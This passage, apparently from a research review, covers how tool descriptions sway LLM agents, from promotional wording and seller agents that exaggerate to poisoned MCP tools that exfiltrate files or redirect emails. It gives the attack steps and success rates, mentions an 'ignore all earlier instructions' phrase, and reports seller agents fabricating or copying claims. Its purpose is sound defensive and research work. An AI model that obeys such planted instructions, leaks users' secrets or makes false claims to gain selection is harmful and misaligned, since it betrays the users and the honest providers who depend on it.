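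A malicious provider can use the same approach. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) built tools that steal personal data and searched for metadata that would get agents to call them. The text only made the tool sound useful, with words such as "comprehensive", and contained no hidden instructions. The tool collected private details through its parameters.

Their search generates candidates in batches and scores each one by how often the agent calls it, plus a bonus for improving on the candidate it came from:

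$$V = p + \lambda\,(p - p_{\text{parent}})$$

With λ set to 0.5, for example, a candidate that rises from 40% to 60% scores 0.70 and ranks ahead of one that stays at 65%, which scores 0.65. The bonus steers the search towards texts that are still improving.

Mo and colleagues ran agents through simulated work in ten fields, including finance and healthcare. Each agent had a user profile with 11 kinds of personal data, which its system prompt told it not to disclose. When the attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools, the agents called the malicious tool in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. Without this knowledge, attackers got rates from 23% for GPT-4o-mini to 83% for Gemma 3 27B. Agents that called the tool almost always handed over the private data.

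These rates aren't comparable with ToolTweak's, because an agent doing a job in several steps can call the malicious tool as well as the legitimate ones, so the tool doesn't have to be chosen over a rival. The three open models still completed at least 97% of their tasks when an informed attacker targeted them, which would make the theft hard to notice. The elaborate search also contributed less than the headline rates suggest, since asking a language model for attractive metadata already achieved 72% to 90% when the attacker knew the field.

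Mo and colleagues repeated the test with the tools connected through MCP. An informed attacker still succeeded 81% to 88% of the time, so MCP gave little protection.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes promotional wording, which it calls "preference manipulation", among twelve attacks on MCP agents. The attacker copies an honest tool's description and adds a boast at the start, such as a claim to be the best tool in the world. The benchmark covers ten models and 405 tools, and it runs real tools instead of simulating their answers. Its highest attack success rate, 75.83%, comes from a set of tests that also includes planted instructions and fake error messages, so it doesn't measure the effect of promotional wording alone.

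### Has the effect shrunk in newer models?

Zhang and colleagues found that stronger models were more vulnerable to attacks in general, and attributed this to the models' greater skill at calling tools and following instructions. For promotional wording, Wang provides the most direct comparison over time, having tested Faghih and colleagues' assertive sentence on two 2026 models. Each model had to call exactly one of two tools.

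If a model has no preference between two tools, each gets half the calls, so wording can raise one tool's share by at most 50 percentage points. Adding the assertive sentence raised it by 49 points on GPT-5.4-nano and 38 on GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-4.1's ratio of 7.48 to 1 corresponds to a gain of about 38 points. The comparison is rough because GPT-4.1 could call both tools, but there is no sign that the effect is weaker in the newer models.

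Wang's main experiment tested praise alone, without any instruction to call the tool. Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis in advance, padded the descriptions to equal length, and used a script to check that the praise contained no numbers or words about what the tool could do. There were four kinds:

| Text added | Gain on GPT-5.4-nano | Gain on GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative ("world-class") | 31 points | 39 points |
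| Popularity among developers | 18 points | 16 points |
| Endorsement by experts | 7 points | 24 points |
| Promise of delighted users | 6 points | 4 points |
| All four kinds of praise | 44 points | 43 points |
| A checkable specification, no praise | 28 points | 40 points |

The last row is the most worrying for honest providers, because a concrete fact, such as the resolution of a weather model's grid, drew about as many calls as a single empty superlative. The combined praise also worked on types of task that Wang had set aside until the analysis was final, with gains of 35 and 31 points. The effects of the single kinds weren't statistically significant there, but that test could only have detected large effects.

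False claims added little to the effect of praise. In an earlier exploratory experiment on four models, Wang added invented statistics and endorsements to tool descriptions already full of superlatives, and the tools' overall share of calls fell by 2 points. GPT-5.4-mini picked the tools 84% of the time with the invented evidence, down from 96% without it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main exception in Wang's tests. In another exploratory experiment, it chose sales copy over a neutral description in 68% of trials, compared with 81% to 95% for the four other models, and no single kind of praise clearly affected its choices. Its tendency to pick the second tool may partly explain this apparent resistance, because it chose the sales copy 89% of the time in the two types of task where that tendency was weak.

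The closest evidence for larger and newer models comes from a test of product pages, not tools. Kong and colleagues found that text tuned by the CORE method strongly affected ChatGPT with GPT-6 but usually backfired on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

So the effect hasn't generally shrunk. It is as large in OpenAI's small 2026 models as it was in GPT-4.1, and the differences between developers' models are bigger than any visible trend over time. The tests with interchangeable tools described here stop at GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they don't show how the largest current models behave.

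### When the praised tool is the wrong one

A user loses nothing when praise decides between two equally good tools, so Wang also tested cases where the praised tool couldn't do the job. Praise never led either model to pick a tool that covered the wrong country or language. For example, when the user asked about Nairobi, both models rejected a weather tool limited to the United States, however good its description sounded.

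Numerical limits were different. Praise raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-nano picked a tool with too low a limit from 16% to 51%, and raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate from zero to 21%. The results for GPT-5.4-nano varied widely by task:

| The task needs | The praised tool's limit | Wrong picks without praise | Wrong picks with praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB | 50% | 80% |
| 15 search sources | 5 results | 8% | 68% |
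| A 5-minute program run | 10 seconds | 8% | 50% |
| 40 meeting attendees | 5 attendees | 5% | 35% |
| 120 email recipients | 3 recipients | 0% | 20% |
| 250,000 rows of data | 1,000 rows | 3% | 13% |

The worst results came where the model had to convert units or where the shortfall was fairly small. Six tasks are too few to show why, and Wang made this breakdown after seeing the data. GPT-5.4-mini made far fewer mistakes. Wang tested it on four of the tasks in the table, and it went wrong only on web search, where praise raised its wrong picks from zero to 43%. A more capable model may therefore rarely choose a tool that can't do the job, but still be swayed by praise when choosing between equivalent tools.

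Wang also tested whether praise could make models more likely to pick a tool that required unnecessary access to personal data. It had almost no effect, at most 3 points. However, the requests in that test stated explicitly that the task needed no personal data, which made the right choice easier than it would usually be.

### How far the results carry over to real agents

Most of these experiments offered the model two to five tools, but most real tools have far more competitors. More competitors don't necessarily weaken the effect. When Wang put one promoted tool among five, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked it in every trial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 47% of trials, against 20% expected by chance. In a very large catalogue, a tool may also have to turn up in a search before the model sees its description.

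The experiments also left out most of what a buyer would normally consider, including prices, independent ratings and records of past results. Such information could outweigh a boast in a tool's description, particularly if an agent has a record of the tool failing last time.

Familiarity with a provider can also affect which tool a model picks. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 3.5 million tokens of text filled with one tool's metadata. The tool's description stayed the same, but its selection rate rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below an even share of 20%. A well-known provider may have a similar advantage over an unknown one.

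Wang ran a small test with descriptions copied from live registries to make the comparison more realistic. GPT-5.4-mini chose Brave's search tool over DuckDuckGo's in 97.5% of trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 72.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was evenly split. But those tools differ in brand and function as well as wording, and a second set of real descriptions gave mixed results.

The largest effects also depend on competitors not editing their own descriptions. When Faghih and colleagues gave one tool the assertive sentence and its competitor the combined edit, the ten models overall chose the two tools at nearly equal rates, 36.8% and 38.3%.

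## What happens when every provider optimises its description?

Once every provider praises its tool, the praise gives none of them an advantage, but a provider that drops it alone loses calls. Wang estimates that when GPT-5.4-nano chooses between two equivalent tools that both carry four kinds of praise, a provider that removes its own falls from 50% of the calls to about 4%. Keeping the praise is therefore profitable unless it costs more than 92% of the value of an equal share of the calls.

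Real tools described as doing the same thing can perform differently, so it matters to users whether agents can still find a good one after every provider has rewritten its description. Tang and colleagues tested this with real tools in September 2026. They call the growth of claims in tool descriptions "toolflation", by analogy with monetary inflation.

### A market with agents on both sides

Tang and colleagues built one market for Amazon data and one for Instagram data, using tools from the Apify store. For each, they searched the store for the platform's name and took the ten most used tools, with at most one per vendor. All ten Amazon tools were described as sources of Amazon data, but they did different jobs: two collected product details, three collected search results, two covered bestseller lists, two collected reviews, and one was a database of sellers' contact details.

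Each question asked for one field of one target, such as a particular product's bestseller rank. Each platform had 360 questions, covering twelve fields for each of thirty targets that ranged from famous to obscure. Before the market opened, the researchers ran every tool on every target and graded the results by fixed rules, so they knew which questions each tool could answer regardless of its description.

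The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, the buyer started a new session, read the ten descriptions in a new random order and called one tool. The researchers then looked up whether that tool would have answered.

Each tool also had a seller agent, which could rewrite the description once per round, in up to 300 characters. The seller saw the vendor's original description, the tool's input schema and one real output record. It also saw every rival's current description and how often the buyer had picked each tool in the previous round. The researchers told it only that its objective was to be selected more often in the next round, without asking for honesty or suggesting exaggeration.

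All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model, which was Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Combining the five seller models with two buyers and two platforms gave 20 markets. Each market started with the vendors' own descriptions and then went through 19 rounds of rewriting. The buyer faced all 360 questions in every round.

### Measuring success and exaggeration

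A buyer's success rate is the share of questions for which it picks a tool that can answer. Two benchmarks put that rate in context. The random-choice rate ρ is what a buyer would achieve by picking tools blindly, and the best-possible rate β is what it would achieve by always picking a tool that can answer, if there is one:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} c(t,q), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\max_{t}\, c(t,q)$$

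Here *Q* is the set of questions, *n* is the number of tools, and *c*(*t*, *q*) is 1 if tool *t* can answer question *q* and 0 if it can't. Suppose there are three tools and four questions about one product:

| Question | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C | Chance that a random pick works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| Rating | Yes | No | No | 1/3 |
| Bestseller rank | No | Yes | No | 1/3 |
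| Specification table | No | No | No | 0 |

The random-choice rate is the average of the last column, 33%. The best-possible rate is 75%, because three of the four questions have at least one tool that can answer them. A buyer who always used tool A would get only 50%. To reach 75%, the buyer has to match each question to the right tool, which requires informative descriptions.

In the real markets, an agent that picks tools at random would answer 28% of the questions on Amazon and 35% on Instagram, while the best possible rates are 98% and 94%. The best Amazon tool answered 92% of the questions, the second best answered 83%, and four tools answered none.

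To measure exaggeration, a language model marked which of the twelve fields each description claimed. Tang and colleagues call a claim unsupported if the field is missing from the output record that the seller saw. They call it overclaimed if the tool returned the field for fewer than half of the 30 targets. With *K* for the fields a description claims, *E* for those in the seller's record and *D* for those the tool returns for at least half of the targets, the averages per description are:

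$$u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|K_t \setminus E_t|, \qquad o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|K_t \setminus D_t|$$

Suppose the seller of tool B sees a record with a price, a bestseller rank and a brand, and claims that the tool returns all three plus a rating. The rating is unsupported because it isn't in the record, and overclaimed because the tool never returns it. If the tool returns a brand for only 10 of the 30 products, the brand is overclaimed too, although the seller had good reason to list it after seeing it in the record.

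Tang and colleagues treat unsupported claims as a measure of honesty and overclaimed fields as a measure of accuracy. An unsupported claim is not conclusive proof that the seller lied, because a single record can lack a field that the tool usually returns. Two of the tools also never produced a usable record, so every field their sellers named counted as unsupported. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the claims and was also one of the sellers, but a second judge, Claude Opus 5, agreed with 97% to 99% of its decisions.

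### How far the claims grew

The optimised descriptions claimed more fields than the vendors' originals did in all 20 markets. On Amazon, the originals overclaimed 0.4 fields on average. In the last five rounds, that average was 0.9 to 1.6 with four of the seller models and 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Instagram, it rose from 0.2 to between 0.4 and 1.0 with the same four models, and to 4.4 with Gemini.

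The gap in unsupported claims was just as wide. Under the four milder models, the final descriptions averaged at most 0.8 unsupported claims, because sellers mostly added fields from their own records, but they didn't remove the unsupported claims that vendors had already made. The Gemini sellers' final descriptions averaged 4.7 on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, and about half of their claims were missing from the record the sellers had seen.

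The Gemini sellers also copied whichever descriptions were winning. The average similarity between descriptions rose from 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 means that two descriptions share no words and 1 means that they use exactly the same ones. In one Amazon round, the descriptions of six tools began with the opening sentence of a product scraper's description, which their sellers had copied.

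The database of sellers' contact details couldn't answer a single one of the 360 questions. With Gemini as its seller and Claude Code as the buyer, its history went like this:

| Round | What the description offered | Times picked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Contact details of Amazon sellers | 0 |
| 2 | Data on sellers, stores and products | 0 |
| 4 | Product data first, seller data second | 10 |
| 6 | Product data, in a successful rival's wording | 17 |
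| 8 | Contact details of sellers again | 0 |
| 12 | Product data | 40 |
| 19 | Product data, now including sales volume | 35 |

The buyer picked the tool 53 times in its peak round. With each of the four other seller models, the same tool ended the experiment with an accurate description, and the same buyer never picked it in the final round. Claude Opus 5's description began by stating that the tool covered sellers, not products, which was useful to buyers but gained the vendor nothing.

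### What buyers and the best tools lost

This table gives results for the last five rounds. The ranges cover the two buyer agents, and the best tool's share is the average for both.

| Sellers' model | Buyer success, Amazon | Best tool's share, Amazon | Buyer success, Instagram | Best tool's share, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vendors' originals) | 87–89% | 63% | 74–80% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91–92% | 70% | 78–92% | 75% |
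| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83–93% | 49% | 89–92% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89–94% | 47% | 90–93% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87–90% | 21% | 75% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29–31% | 11% | 40% | 16% |

With Gemini as the seller model, Amazon buyers did barely better than the 28% they would have got by choosing at random. They chose the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of questions on the two platforms, compared with 8% to 25% under the other seller models. Because the list order was random, these choices were close to random too. A real host that always listed its tools in the same order would probably send most of those calls to the first provider. Tools that could answer almost nothing received a quarter to two fifths of the questions, though no buyer had chosen them under the original descriptions.

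With the other four models as sellers, Tang and colleagues found that buyers' success rates ended above their starting level in 11 of 16 markets and never fell more than seven percentage points below it. The largest gain was on Instagram, where Claude Code's success rate rose from 74% to 93% with Grok sellers. The sellers' edits added a few false fields but also replaced vague phrases such as "all fields" with lists of what the tool returned, which helped buyers identify the capable tools.

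The best tool often lost calls to competitors even when buyers were served about as well as before. Its share of calls fell by at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. With DeepSeek sellers on Amazon, its share fell by two thirds, from 63% to 21%, but buyers' success hardly changed because other capable tools could answer the same questions.

Those shares also combine buyers that chose very differently. With GPT-5.6 Sol sellers on Amazon, the best tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's. A provider that tunes its description for one agent may lose another agent's business without knowing why.

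### One sentence about accuracy

The researchers reran part of the Amazon experiment for ten rounds with different instructions to the sellers, using Claude Code as the buyer. One version added a sentence telling sellers to describe only what the tool returns and not to claim fields it doesn't deliver. In the second half of the run, buyers facing Gemini sellers succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 41% under the original instruction. Unsupported claims fell from 3.9 per description to 0.8.

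Buyer success fell to 30% when the Gemini sellers were told instead that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. GPT-5.6 Sol sellers behaved much the same under all three instructions, with buyer success at 92% or 93%.

So the collapse was easy to prevent, at least with this model. But the vendor writes the seller's instructions and profits from the extra calls. The sentence may also be less reliable than this result suggests. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four older models wrote product listings from real brand catalogues, under instructions to win the sale or match a rival. Even when the models were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the attributes they added were false.

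Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, including a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning describing the reputation penalty for false claims made a large difference, and only on two of the four models. Even then, fabrication stayed at 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash under pressure to win.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap in their results. Yang and colleagues pressed their sellers to beat a rival, while Tang and colleagues' accuracy sentence followed a neutral objective. The models were also at least a generation older. Nobody has tried the accuracy sentence together with revenue pressure in the tool market, the combination a struggling vendor would be most likely to produce.

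### Which predictions of the theory held

The theories of cheap talk and the market for lemons predict that sellers will make whatever claims win sales, that buyers will stop learning anything from those claims, and that good products will gain no advantage from their quality. All three happened with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sellers copied the winning claims, buyers chose by position, and the best tool's share on Amazon fell to 11%, close to the 10% it would have received from an equal split among ten tools.

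Under the other four models, only the first prediction held, and only weakly. Claims grew but stayed informative, even though the contact database shows that a seller could win dozens of calls by lying. The theory assumes that sellers take every profitable opportunity to exaggerate, but most of these models passed up many of them, and buyers had no other protection.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found that the amount of deception varied substantially between model families. The study tested 18 models as customer-service agents, giving each an incentive to deny a customer's claim. It first checked that the model knew what the customer was entitled to, so ignorance can't account for the false statements.

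In less controlled settings, false claims may often come from carelessness rather than an intention to deceive. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. They classified 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims, though nobody had told the agents to deceive. Among the flagged emails with a record of the agent's reasoning, only 15% showed a deliberate intention, and in the main analysis none of those were false factual claims. The agents also rarely checked a fact before asserting it. Some of Gemini's unsupported fields may be careless too, but carelessness doesn't explain why a contact database's description kept returning to a product scraper's sales pitch after each spell without customers.

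### What the tool market left out

Tang and colleagues removed almost everything except the descriptions, so that only the text could change the buyers' choices. This makes the cause clear, but real agents usually have more information to base their choices on.

The experiment's most important omission may be the input schemas, which a model using MCP would normally see. The contact database let users filter sellers by category and country, so a buyer that could see its schema would probably have noticed that there was nowhere to enter a product. Buyers in the experiment also couldn't switch tools after a failed call or remember the failure next time. An agent that can do both would still lose time and money on bad tools, but it would eventually get an answer more than 30% of the time.

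Prices, vendor names and usage counts were missing too. Reputation only partly restrained sellers in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a market with GPT-4o agents as buyers and sellers. Buyers could see each seller's past ratings. Sellers earned $4 for honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 for passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. About 13% of sales were counterfeits, and every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, when bad ratings would no longer hurt them.

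Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, which the buyer could win by proving the claim false. A seller caught cheating now lost $2 on the sale. Counterfeits fell to about 3% of sales, and both sellers' profits and buyers' benefits rose. The direction of this result is more informative than its size, because the researchers chose payoffs that made cheating profitable without deposits and loss-making with them.

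It is also unclear what happens when sellers in the same market run on different models. In the experiment, all sellers in a given tool market ran on the same model, whereas a real registry would have some restrained sellers and some that exaggerate freely. The restrained sellers might lose most of their calls, or their accurate descriptions might be distinctive enough for buyers to keep finding them. Honest providers would most want to know how a capable tool with an accurate description fares against rivals with inflated ones, but the experiment did not include this case.

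The inflated descriptions existed only in the simulation. A vendor in a public store must obey advertising laws, might face customer complaints, and may edit what its agent writes. But real vendors can repeat the process for many more than 19 rounds.

### Other markets, and training on sales

Buyers can also stop comparing products for reasons unrelated to wording. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents contacted businesses such as restaurants, which replied with offers. The agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never the third. A business therefore gained more from answering quickly than from having a better or cheaper product.

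Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses manipulative descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or planted instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models often fell for them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did. Yet Sonnet 4.5 was also one of two models that, in some tests, always took the first offer. The sellers never adapted to what worked, so the experiment measures how buyers respond to manipulation, not how it spreads.

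In all of these experiments, the sellers' behaviour came from a prompt. A vendor could go further and train a model on its sales. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronics, simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winning pitches. The prompts told the models to stay truthful.

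The paper's headline is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is a relative increase for one version of Llama, whose share of misleading pitches rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%. Qwen's share rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under one training method that brought it almost no extra sales, so more deception didn't always come with more sales. Training did make Llama more persuasive, as people preferred the trained model's pitches to the original's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

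## How does a poisoned tool description misdirect an agent, and how often does it work?

A poisoned tool description presents a harmful action as a normal part of using a tool, and a susceptible agent carries it out along with the user's request. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli measured success rates ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

### A calculator that asked for private files

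The security company Invariant Labs disclosed the attack in April 2025. Its researchers built an MCP server with a single tool that added two numbers. The tool also had a third input, a text field for a side note, and its description contained a block of instructions for the model. They connected the server to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and asked for a sum. The attack then went like this:

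1. Cursor put the whole description into the model's context, but showed the user only that the tool existed.
2. The model read that the tool would fail unless it first opened two files, one with the user's MCP settings and one with a login key.
3. The agent opened both files, using its ordinary access to the user's machine.
4. It called the calculator with the two numbers and put the contents of the files in the side note.
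5. It gave the user the answer and an explanation of addition. It didn't mention the files, because the description also asked it not to.

The calculator's code did nothing but add, and the theft happened because a server receives whatever the agent puts into a call.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) identifies three parts of an effective poisoned description: a condition for acting, the harmful action, and a plausible reason for it. In Invariant's demonstration, the condition was any use of the calculator, the action was copying the files, and the reason given was that the tool would otherwise fail. A model can't easily dismiss such a reason, because legitimate tools also have strange requirements and the model doesn't see the tool's code.

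A bare command works much less well than an instruction written for a tool description. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode followed 0.1% of them, compared with 41.8% of the instructions written for descriptions. A command in a tool result is the latest text the model has read, but in a description it is one line among many definitions, with nothing to connect it to the user's request.

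*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that websites offer to agents. As a control, it included a tool with a neutral name and description, which none of the three models ever called. With a misleading description, the models called the malicious tool in 59% of cases on average. This fell to 17% when the tool's name didn't clash with an existing one, so the name contributed as well.

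### Poisoning that works through honest tools

The calculator attack requires the agent to call the poisoned tool. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies implicit tool poisoning, in which the agent misuses a legitimate tool without ever calling the poisoned one.

Suppose a user has a legitimate server for reading and writing files, and installs a second server whose only tool is described as a security check. The description includes a rule that the agent must read a certain login key before any file operation. When the user asks for a new document, the agent reads the key with the legitimate server's file reader, then creates the document. The attack works without the poisoned tool ever running, because the tool's description only has to be in the model's context.

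A log of this session would contain only calls to trusted tools. Restricting what the new tool may do wouldn't help either, since the trusted tool already has permission to read files. However, the attacker still needs a second step to get the key, such as making the agent send an email or a web request.

Invariant Labs' second demonstration used tool shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses a different, legitimate tool. The researchers again used a calculator and claimed in its description that, for technical reasons, the agent had to send every email to one particular address and put the real recipient in the body. The user also had a legitimate email tool from another provider, which worked correctly. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address instead.

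Shadowing of this kind alters an argument, the value an agent supplies for one of a tool's inputs. An attacker can also alter the arguments of the poisoned tool itself. In an example from *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a summary of a project report, but a poisoned description of the file-reading tool leads the agent to request the file containing the user's login key instead. With a payment tool, the same trick could change who receives the money.

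Altered arguments are hard to notice because the agent calls the tool the user expects, when the user expects it. A confirmation window that showed only "Send email?" would look normal, and the user would have to check the address to notice the change.

### Schemas, results and later changes

Besides planting instructions in a tool's parameter schema, an attacker can add an input that the tool doesn't need, and many agents will fill it in. Zhang and colleagues include this attack in MCP Security Bench as "out-of-scope parameter". One of the benchmark's tools looks up details of national parks but also has an input for the name of the language model the agent runs on.

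Attackers can also put instructions in a tool's results. The tool might return a fake error message with directions for fixing the error, or a fake user message that sets a new task. Under the definitions used here, this is indirect prompt injection rather than tool poisoning, because the metadata is clean. This helps the attacker because someone who reviews the description before installing the tool will find nothing wrong.

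Review also fails against a rug pull, in which a provider changes a tool's metadata or behaviour after users have approved it. A provider might run an honest weather tool for months, then add a harmful instruction to its description. The client requests the list of tools again in a later session, receives the new text, and passes it to the model. The user may never see the change. An attacker could also do this by buying or breaking into an honest provider's server.

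Agents may be more likely to obey an instruction when it appears in a tool they already have. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned tools on eight models from 2024 and 2025. Instructions in newly added tools succeeded 82.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for instructions added to tools the agent already had. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to trust in familiar tools, but they also worded the second kind of attack differently, disguising it as routine maintenance, which could explain some of the gap.

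### The first benchmarks

Invariant Labs had shown in two demonstrations that the attack was possible. MCPTox was the first large attempt to measure how often it works. Wang and colleagues took the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers, with 353 tools, and had language models help write 1,348 test cases. Each case paired a harmless request with one poisoned tool. The researchers added the tool to the server's list, gave the model the request and recorded which tool call it wrote. An attack succeeded if the model tried to carry out the harmful action with one of the server's legitimate tools.

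The tests covered 16 models, some both with and without reasoning, for a total of 20 configurations. Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and the highest rate was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered an argument worked best, averaging 46.7%, and the implicit "security check" kind described above worked least well, at 26.7%. Starting the planted text with a stock phrase, such as an order to ignore all earlier instructions, raised success by less than 3 percentage points.

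Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the planted instruction, which doesn't mean it recognised the attack. In another 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these as failures because the attack was supposed to work through a legitimate tool, so their success rate excludes some cases in which the description did mislead the model.

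Zhang and colleagues built a broader benchmark, with 2,000 test cases covering tool names, descriptions, inputs and results. They checked the state of the machine after each test, for example whether a file had changed. The average success rate across all models and attacks was 40.35%.

| Attack | Average success | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an input the tool doesn't need | 76.5% | 93.8% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
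| Impersonating the user in a result | 45.7% | 46.9% | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| Fake error message in a result | 39.2% | 65.9% | 64.9% | 1.3% |
| Planted instruction in a description | 20.2% | 66.9% | 2.6% | 48.9% |

The first row may be less alarming than it looks, because the information at stake could be as minor as the model's name, which an agent might reasonably share. GPT-5's results are the most instructive, since it resisted almost all instructions in tool results but followed nearly half of those in tool descriptions. A developer can evidently protect a model against one form of injection and leave it open to another.

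Like Zhang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable.

### A test that ran the calls

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the newest broad measurement on 22–24 July 2026 and published it in November. They tested every combination of 18 models, 12 agent frameworks and 45 attack scenarios, or 9,720 in all. An agent framework is the software that connects a model to its tools, although one of the 12 was OpenAI's plain programming interface, included as a baseline.

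In each test, the agent connected to an honest server and a malicious one. The honest server could read, write and list files, and send and fetch data over the web. The researchers planted a secret in a file in the agent's working folder, gave the agent a harmless task, and watched for signs that it had followed the poisoned text. They also ran a web server that stood in for the attacker's and logged every request, so they could confirm from that log, rather than from the agent's own record, that data had left the agent.

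The overall success rate of 22.9% represents 2,113 successful attacks, with evidence of different strengths:

| Evidence | Successes |
|---|---|
| The secret arrived at the attacker's web server | 255 |
| The agent contacted that server, but without the secret | 487 |
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but the server logged no request | 1,371 |

The proven thefts are a lower bound on the harm, and the full 22.9% measures how often the agent did something the attacker wanted. In 290 of the cases in the last row, the agent opened the secret file, which doesn't involve the network. In another 1,067, it called a tool on the malicious MCP server and included the attacker's web address. The researchers had built that tool to record the call and return a dummy reply, so no web request could follow. A real attacker would run the MCP server too, and would already have whatever the agent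 had put into the call.

The results are fairly stable. When the researchers ran all 9,720 tests twice, the overall rate differed by 0.1 percentage points and 93.5% of individual outcomes were the same. They also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework, and no framework had a deliberate defence. These are the rates by developer:

| Developer | Attack success rate |
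|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6%; V3.2: 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| Mistral | Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Large 3: 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
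| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

Fable 5's figure comes from 2 successful attacks in 465 valid tests. It excludes tests in which the model provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. Nothing is stolen when a request is blocked, so it would make no sense to count these tests as successful attacks, which would raise the rate to 13.5%.

Explicit refusals used to be rare in every model, but Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 223 of 530 tests, citing the poisoned description as the reason. Recognising an attack doesn't always prevent a model from carrying it out. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. The most susceptible models, including Nova Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, complied without any sign that they had noticed the attack.

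### Which attacks worked

Shaikh and Montaruli also report success rates by class of attack. Interpreting these rates requires knowing how many scenarios each class contains. Each scenario ran on up to 216 combinations of model and framework, so a class with about 210 results contains only one scenario.

| Class of attack | Scenarios | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter binding (manipulating the values in a call) | 1 | 51.9% |
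| Tool poisoning through the description | 26 | 27.2% |
| Confused deputy (getting the agent to misuse its own permissions) | 3 | 25.7% |
| Instructions in annotations | 1 | 24.3% |
| Instructions diluted in a long context | 1 | 24.2% |
| Semantic shadowing of another tool | 1 | 13.9% |
| Memory poisoning | 5 | 11.5% |
| False claims of authority from the protocol | 1 | 3.3% |
| Invisible characters | 1 | 0.0% |

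Only the figure for description poisoning is based on many different texts. Adding a single new scenario could change the others a lot. For instance, the zero for invisible characters means that one hidden message failed on every model, but a different message might work.

The top row comes from only one scenario, but it is more believable because Wang and colleagues also found altered arguments to be the most effective attack, using hundreds of cases and different models. Both results fit the idea that a model is less likely to reject a tool call that the user asked for.

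Success also varied within the description class. Planted instructions worked 66.0% of the time when they were written in Chinese or German and presented the theft as a compliance requirement. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that models' safety training is weaker outside English, but their test can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the compliance claim.

### Why the rates differ so much between studies

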